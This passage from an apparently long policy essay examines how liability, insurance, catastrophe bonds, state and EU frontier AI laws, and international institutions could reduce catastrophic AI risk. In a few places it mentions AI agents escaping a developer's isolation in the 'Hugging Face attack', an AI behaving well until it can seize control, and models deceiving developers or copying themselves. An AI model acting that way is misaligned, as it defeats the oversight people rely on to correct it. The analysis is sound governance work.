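Under compulsory insurance, developers pay premiums every year, whether or not there is an accident. If insurers charge careless developers more, those developers have a reason to improve. The law has to require the insurance, because a company gains nothing by insuring itself against damages it could never pay.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses nuclear power as the model for AI liability. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes. Victims could sue only the developers, so insurers would know whose conduct to inspect.

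However, insurers do not have enough money for the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In the example, adding a policy of that size to the developer's own $50 billion would raise its expected payments from $50 million to about $70 million a year, assuming the premium equals the expected claims. The expected harm would still be $1 billion. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which a single trillion-dollar disaster would nearly exhaust.

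Nuclear power is also a poor example of doing without regulation, because a federal agency licenses and inspects the plants. Trout does not claim insurance can fully replace regulation. He hopes insurers would develop better risk models and safer designs, which would make efficient rules easier to write.

### A government indemnity with risk-priced fees

Trout's other 2024 proposal is for disasters too large for any insurer. The government would promise to cover them, and developers would have to pay a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous it is. The US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar promise, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

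An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is. Nobody can check their answers against a record of past disasters, so Trout proposes paying them through a method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. If the experts expect 10 percent of the group to call a risk high and 30 percent do so, those 30 percent earn a bonus. In theory, experts who believe that most of the others are honest will earn the most by answering honestly. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

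Some of the money would go to safety research, and the government would contribute most to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, the government adds nothing to a single company's gift of $4 million, but adds $12 million if four companies give $1 million each.

The survey can reward experts for answering honestly, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. In the worked example, the fees should total $1 billion a year if the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent and $10 billion if it is 1 percent. In AI Impacts' survey, a change of wording alone doubled the median estimate.

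*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that no government could credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so taxpayers already carry this risk and developers pay nothing for it. That is a good reason to charge developers a fee, but the fee might still be too low, especially if they lobbied to reduce it.

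### Shared liability among developers

Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. The US agency that insures bank deposits uses a similar risk-based formula to charge banks.

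If the other developers could together raise $450 billion, victims in the worked example could collect $500 billion instead of $50 billion. The developer at fault would still lose only its own $50 billion, so its incentives would hardly change. But its rivals would expect to lose $450 million a year because of the risk it posed. Friedman thinks they would respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and sharing techniques for controlling AI.

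Friedman's plan would need a statute, and probably an exemption from competition law so that rivals could make such agreements. He acknowledges that it would achieve little if courts rarely found developers liable.

If a company's rivals must help pay for harm it causes, the rules have to specify when they start paying. The company has the strongest reason to be careful if its rivals pay only after it has run out of money. But Friedman worries that its bankruptcy could disrupt important safety work, or let less scrupulous competitors acquire its staff and technology.

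The shared fund might also shrink when victims needed it. Reti and Weil expect a severe AI disaster to lower the share prices of AI companies generally, which would leave the other companies less able to pay. Another weakness is that the formula uses computing power and revenue, which indicate a developer's size better than its caution.

### Catastrophe bonds

With a catastrophe bond, investors put up the money before anything happens. A developer would set up a separate company to hold it in safe assets and would pay the investors interest each year. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damages instead of back to the investors. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Because the money is already set aside, it is still there if the developer goes bankrupt.

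Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and, because the risk is so uncertain, would demand 10 to 14 percent interest. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The interest rate would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

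Weil and Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is half a percent of the damage in the worked example. A discount on a $10 million bill is also unlikely to change a company's mind about releasing a valuable model.

The bond's terms must define what counts as a catastrophe. Payment after a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but such events are hard to define. The bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a certain total. This avoids arguments over which company was to blame, but weakens each company's reason to be careful. One reader objected that there would be no courts, measurement or industry in the catastrophes people worry about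 most.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be informative, because the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. The lack of buyers could equally mean that investors didn't understand the terms. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about the risk than investors do, so the bonds would still depend on standards and audits.

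### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In his 2025 article, Trout tries to work out when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but he states that the company did not fund the research.

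Insurers can improve on a company's own choices only if something has distorted those choices. A company has some reason to protect its customers, who can buy another product if they think its own is dangerous, but other potential victims have no such influence. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, and to do little about small, frequent accidents or accidents that harm customers.

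Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, was not the main distortion among large AI companies. He asked whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily have paid. Many of the startups probably could not. The answer was less clear for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they might have been able to raise more money from investors. Trout concluded that other problems matter at least as much, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it.

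This result depends on the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because it is about the most that insurers could cover. That makes sense for working out what insurance could fix, but it doesn't show that any of these companies could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

There is some evidence that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower, which found that oil and gas drilling companies had better outcomes when they had to carry insurance. Drilling accidents are much smaller and more common than an AI catastrophe, so insurers can learn from them. Trout also lists cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially and hide information.

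For AI, Trout recommends a law that would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover a few large developers, and only for catastrophes. No developer could meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout thinks a broader requirement that also covered routine accidents would be worse.

He argues that solvency rules already force insurers to study rare disasters, since European insurers must hold enough capital to survive anything short of a 1-in-200-year loss. The disaster in the worked example is a 1-in-1,000-year event, so such a rule would not by itself make an insurer prepare for it.

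### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

While researchers designed these schemes, some commercial insurers sold policies written for AI, and others removed AI coverage from their ordinary policies.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | Munich Re | Covers AI models that perform worse than their makers guaranteed |
| April 2025 | Armilla | Launched AI liability cover, worth up to $25 million since January 2026 |
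| July 2025 | AIUC | Introduced cover of up to $50 million for AI agents, tied to an audit |
| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Filed a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy |
| December 2025 | Coalition | Announced cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes |
| January 2026 | Verisk | Brought in standard wording that US insurers can use to exclude generative AI |

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In cases where a policy had any bearing on a threat, the policy appeared to cover the threat 53 percent of the time and exclude it 20 percent of the time. In the remaining cases it did neither, so a court might have to decide. The 53 percent figure is an upper limit because the study relied on public material such as product pages.

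The exclusions matter because businesses rely on general liability policies for many kinds of accident, and an insurer that excludes a danger has no reason to inspect for it. Verisk's broadest form removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

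The available policies are also small. A limit of $50 million is one twenty-thousandth of the damage in the worked example. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of the insurer Testudo says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not paid the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

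AI losses are hard to insure because they could be linked as well as large. Insurers can pay claims out of premiums because their customers rarely suffer losses all at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at the same time. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such linked losses. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that would sell this cover, still think that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

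### When nobody is left to sue

After human extinction, nobody could sue, and no insurer or government could pay. Liability and insurance can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only by making companies prevent smaller disasters that have the same causes. Trout expects this to help to the extent that the two kinds of risk are correlated.

Whether liability and insurance can substitute for regulation depends on how the danger arises. Weak security and careless testing can cause ordinary break-ins as well as something much worse, so a company that fixed them to avoid lawsuits would also lower the larger risk. But an AI that behaved well until it could seize control would cause no earlier accidents for courts or insurers to learn from. Developers might even neglect this danger to concentrate on failures that lead to claims.

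A government fee is a partial exception, because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. The government's promise to pay would be worthless after an extinction, so the fee would effectively be a tax on dangerous development. It could still discourage a risky training run if the agency's estimate of the risk was roughly right.

The damages Weil proposes would require courts to change established doctrine, and compulsory insurance, shared liability and the government indemnity would all require legislation. Developers could issue catastrophe bonds without new legislation, but they have little reason to pay for protection against damages that courts may never award. A government that preferred these tools to detailed safety rules would still have to decide who is liable, for which harms, and how much cover each developer must carry.

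## National regulation of frontier AI

Unlike liability, which makes a developer pay after something goes wrong, regulation sets rules in advance, and a state can enforce them even if no victim sues. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models. Most of these laws' requirements are about disclosure. Developers have to publish a written plan for managing severe risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train a model.

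### How a frontier AI law works

Illinois has the most demanding of the three state laws. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and was the first state law to require yearly outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A law of this kind must first define which models it covers. Illinois defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield explains that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until after training. A company knows in advance roughly how much computing power it will use. The threshold also excludes small firms, because only five to ten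 companies could afford training on this scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the Illinois threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

1. file a statement with the state's emergency management agency from 2027, naming its main owners, and pay a share of the cost of running the law;
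2. publish a safety framework from 2028, explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages dangers from models it uses only internally;
3. publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model;
4. send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
5. report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
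6. hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, seeking up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The penalty clause has a gap because it applies only to large developers. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train an enormous model. It would have to report incidents, but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

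The bigger limitation is that the Illinois act does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. But the developer may change those rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, without violating the act. The act does prohibit a developer from secretly ignoring a promise that is still on its website.

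The fines are also small. The precaution in the earlier example cost $200 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money would pay a $3 million fine instead. The act has to rely mainly on embarrassment and on the trouble a company would have with customers and investors if a court found it had misled the public about a catastrophe.

### How the four laws differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as Illinois's law and much of the same wording. Both laws follow California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI but has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

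| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
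| Highest fine | 3 percent of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |

The EU has much stronger powers than the states. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a company that does not comply. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single fine in Illinois.

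The EU's rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the market, so they constrain a model less if it never leaves the developer's own computers. New York and Illinois require developers to assess the dangers of internal use and send summaries to the state. Internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI.

California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers will want to offer their models in all three states. The three laws also require much that companies were already doing. New York's legislators stated in the RAISE Act that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. The laws therefore add little burden for careful companies and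 should mainly affect companies that would otherwise publish less.

### Private auditors with a public role

A government may not have enough experts to check frontier models itself. Illinois instead makes developers pay private auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The auditor gets access to the materials it needs, reviews the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The company then publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security details.

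These safeguards rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The audit also covers only whether the company has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The state could address the first problem by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already collects from developers. Fixing the second would require a public safety standard, which these laws do not yet include.

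California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would also give private auditors a public role. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to check AI developers. In the bill's original 2025 version, developers that passed would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The version of AB 1405 that the State Assembly passed in 2025 would have auditors enrol with a state agency.

If auditors need the state's approval, the state can withdraw it from any auditor that passes everything, which gives auditors a reason to be strict. Protection from lawsuits is harder to justify because it removes the incentive that liability provides. The audits would have to be good enough to replace that incentive, and no one has shown that they would be.

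### What the laws do about extinction

None of the three state laws mentions extinction. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In New York and Illinois, the incident must involve a model that:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
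- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

An engineered pandemic or an AI takeover could begin in any of these ways, so the definition covers some routes to extinction. But a developer has the same duties whether the worst case is 51 deaths or human extinction. Because the definition requires a "single incident", it also excludes the gradual dependence on AI that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

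Fines, like lawsuits, would be useless after an extinction. The laws could help prevent one through provisions that produce a warning while people can still act, such as the assessments of internal use and the protection for employees who speak out. A developer must also report it to the state as an incident if a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. This doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke such deception.

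It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack, which led OpenAI to stop some of its training, would have been reportable under this law on catastrophic AI risk. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, so none of the other types of incident would apply. The agents did get around OpenAI's intended isolation, but lawyers could dispute whether they had deceived the company and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

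The EU can do more because it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. But this helps only if the danger comes from the model's release and officials notice the danger in time. The model would also remain available elsewhere, and a recall can't retrieve a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's control.

Belfield's 2024 proposals would let governments act earlier. Developers would first have to tell the government about a large training run, and later have to present a case that it was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually, a regulator could refuse to permit the training or the release of the finished model. To catch secret training runs, auditors could send coded messages to randomly chosen chips in data centres. A chip that failed to respond in time might be being used for undeclared work. Companies that refused to cooperate would lose access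 to advanced chips.

Such a system would address the risk of extinction more directly than any of the four laws. It would also need regulators who can tell from a plan whether a model is safe to train, and probably no one can do that reliably yet.

### What 272 experts think of the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts which risks are worst and who should deal with them. They used a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

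The experts considered 24 risks, but each person rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe for the five risks they rated most severe overall.

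| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5 and 10% |

The estimate for competition fell by more than half, the largest relative drop in the table among the risks with exact figures. If the experts are right, practical measures could make race dynamics much less dangerous. But the study didn't specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different set, and none had to say which ones would work.

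These numbers are not estimates of extinction risk, since a hurricane as costly as Katrina would count as catastrophic on this scale. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The study's participants were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Superforecasters would probably have given lower figures, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

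The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly high. Users and the general public scored 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts thought they were the most vulnerable. This supports the weak form of the institutional claim, since the experts did not want to leave AI safety to developers alone. But the scores measure who the experts thought should act, and do not show that governments would act well.

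### Rules written before anyone understands the danger

A common objection to regulating now is that lawmakers will misjudge the danger. The state laws, for example, use a computing threshold, but Belfield thought training runs could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, which is 2,000 times that threshold. An unchanged threshold would eventually cover many models that were no longer at the frontier. It could also miss dangerous smaller models, which is another instance of the pacing problem.

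If lawmakers write general rules, developers may not know how to comply. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make detailed rules, which it can change more quickly than the legislature can pass a new law. New York and Illinois must also publish yearly reports that can recommend changes to their laws, starting in 2028 and 2029.

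The objection is weak against the duty to report and publish, because that duty produces evidence. It is much stronger against requiring permission to train a model, because a regulator that did not understand the danger might approve a harmful model and block a safe one.

### Companies moving abroad

A developer that moved its offices to another country to escape strict rules would still be subject to the present laws if it kept its customers. New York's law, for example, applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. The developer would have to give up one of its richest markets to avoid paperwork that costs little compared with training a model.

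Companies would be more tempted to relocate if a regulator could delay a training run by months. Belfield proposes tying permission to advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers, so that a company couldn't escape the rules by moving abroad. This works only if the countries that control the supply agree on the rules. National law also can't restrain a foreign developer that doesn't need to do business in the regulating country. That would take action by the developer's own government or an agreement between countries.

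### Whether large firms write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. The risk is high with frontier AI because companies have a lot of money at stake and employ many of the people who understand the models. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition may tempt developers to press governments for weaker rules. If governments gave in, the two groups that the experts hold most responsible would both fail.

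New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the largest fines in the original at $10 million and $30 million, and the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Lawmakers also agreed to replace a threshold based on the cost of computing with the one based on revenue, according to The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). That change created the same gap for rich start-ups as in Illinois.

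These changes are consistent with capture, but they don't prove it. A governor could also want the same rules as California so that companies would not face a different law in every state. Illinois is evidence against a general pattern, because its legislators added the audits that New York had dropped. The bill, which had sponsors from both parties, passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

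Large firms can also capture regulation by supporting rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The revenue threshold largely prevents this, since most duties apply only to companies that can easily afford them.

The risk of regulatory capture is a better reason to keep rules simple than to have none, since without regulation companies have full control over their own precautions. Requirements for public reports and fixed deadlines are harder to influence unnoticed than an official's private decision about whether a model is safe. A licensing system would therefore need stronger protection against capture than the present laws do.

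### Safety lost through delay

Delaying a useful model can lead to deaths. Suppose a model would help doctors save 100,000 lives a year, and a regulator takes three months to review it. During the delay, 25,000 people die whom the model would have helped save. If the review reduces the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 320,000, it saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay, because 8 billion people are at risk. If the worst possible disaster would kill a million people, the review has to reduce its probability by more than 2.5 percentage points.

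Delay is therefore much easier to justify as protection against extinction than against smaller disasters. But a regulator could not show that a review had reduced a risk by 1 in 320,000, and the same argument would justify almost any delay. A delay might even increase the danger if the model would have helped people find security flaws or if a less careful rival took the lead.

The three state laws largely avoid this drawback. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model and doesn't need an official's approval first. This also means that officials can't use these laws to stop a dangerous release.

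### The prospects in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed this on many in Washington being captive to special interests, according to the Springfield Business Journal. A president can quickly undo a rule that rests only on an executive order. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

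Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the 3 November 2026 elections. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the Senate result that night, and Miller (2026) confirmed both majorities in *Balance of power latest*. The new Congress meets in January.

The exact seat counts affect what the new Congress can do. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that on 4 November Democrats and their allies had 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reported that NBC News expected them to win at least 255 of the 435 House seats. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later put the totals at 56 in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. His Senate figure implies that Democrats won both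 undecided seats.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a way for a minority to block a vote. If Wiblin's figures are right and every Democrat supports an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. The veto threshold matters more because Trump opposes binding rules on AI.

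Wiblin thinks there are still ways to make progress:

- Congress could pass measures popular enough to survive a veto, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft.
- It could add AI measures to bills that the government needs, such as the annual defence bill.
- The Senate could question and reject the president's nominees for posts that deal with AI.
- Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about what safety tests they have not published.

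Congressional hearings are the most promising of these routes because they need neither the president's signature nor a two-thirds majority. They could also provide evidence for better laws. The annual defence bill is less certain because the president can veto it. Trump did so in December 2020, although Congress overrode him.

Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But people who support the rules may not choose a candidate on that basis. An AP poll reported in Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) found that the cost of living and government corruption were among voters' main concerns. Even Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the reasons for the election result. A senator who ignores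 the issue may therefore lose few votes.

Wiblin wants Congress to slow the race between developers while AI is near human level, but he does not think two-thirds of the new Congress would vote for strong enough rules. He expects enough votes only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, so he advises people to draft good legislation beforehand. His plan, like Ord's hope for new institutions, depends on a crisis that people survive.

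A federal law could be weaker than the state laws. Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule is substantially equivalent and requires outside audits. But Congress can override state law regardless of those conditions, and a weak national standard that did so would leave less regulation than there is now.

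## International agreements and institutions

A country can regulate its own AI developers well and still be harmed by a careless developer abroad. How much it needs other countries' help depends on how all the countries' efforts combine.

### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of everyone's contributions. Only the largest contribution matters for a best-shot good, such as asteroid defence, where one country that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody, whatever the others do. In a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution matters. While smallpox survived in a single country, travellers could carry it back to all the others, so every country had to keep up its defences. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

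One capable country can provide a best-shot good without a treaty if it is willing to pay, but a weakest-link good requires every country to do its part. As with the unilateralist's curse, each additional country makes a failure more likely. If 190 countries each had an independent 5 percent chance of being careless, the chance that all of them were careful would be about 1 in 17,000.

AI safety looks like a weakest-link good because one uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe wherever it was built. But few companies can afford frontier training, so for now the weakest link is the least careful of a handful of developers, most of them in the United States and China. Their suppliers are few too. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

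A partial agreement would delay superintelligence for some time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

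The number of capable developers will also grow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million six years later, a price thousands of organisations could afford. Two countries could start an agreement, but they would eventually have to bring in the rest of the world or keep control of the chips.

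The weakest-link description also assumes that nobody could contain a dangerous system once it existed. If well-equipped defenders could shut it down, the outcome would depend on the most capable countries as well as the least careful one. Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, since every laboratory can use a technique that one of them publishes, but the technique protects the world from a careless developer only if that developer uses it.

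The eradication of smallpox is a misleading precedent for AI in one respect. The countries where smallpox lasted longest mostly wanted to be rid of it but were poor, so richer countries could help by sending vaccine and money. A careless AI developer would probably be rich and unwilling to slow down unless given a reason to.

### Models of international institutions

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers including employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote one of the first surveys of what international bodies could do about advanced AI. They grouped the possible tasks into four model institutions.

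| Main task | Proposed institution | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to summarise, political pressure |
| Standards and inspection | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Fast-changing risks, states that won't join |
| Building and sharing AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Useful systems can also do harm |
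| Joint safety research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models, taking researchers away from companies |

A scientific commission is the easiest to create because states give up nothing by joining it. It could help them cooperate if it reduced uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous, since groups in the threshold experiments cooperated much better when they knew where the danger began. But agreement on the science does not produce restraint by itself. For example, global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990.

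Standards have more effect if somebody checks that countries follow them. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. It would first test frontier models, then develop safeguards through international summits, monitor whether countries applied them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

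Ho and colleagues mark only two tasks as clearly useful against rivalry between states: monitoring, and control of inputs such as chips. But they expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and auditors would check at random that chips were still where their owners said. Later chips might contain hardware that made checking easier. A state could import advanced chips only if a new agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

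The threat to withhold chips works only on countries that need to import them. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to use access to chips as an incentive, but export controls also give China more reason to make its own.

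Governments could also build frontier AI together. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would move frontier training to a few highly secure sites. In the race model, development is usually safer with fewer competitors. But a partnership that left out China would preserve the most important rivalry and might intensify it. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase, although they would do the most to slow a race.

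Private donors could begin some of this work. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that foundations fund a prototype institution without waiting for a treaty. It would bring regulators from different countries together, employ technical and legal experts, and publish what it learned. They estimate that private US foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy, so donors could afford the prototype. A charity could advise governments and draft standards, but it could not enter a data centre without permission or stop a shipment of chips.

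### How a strict treaty would work

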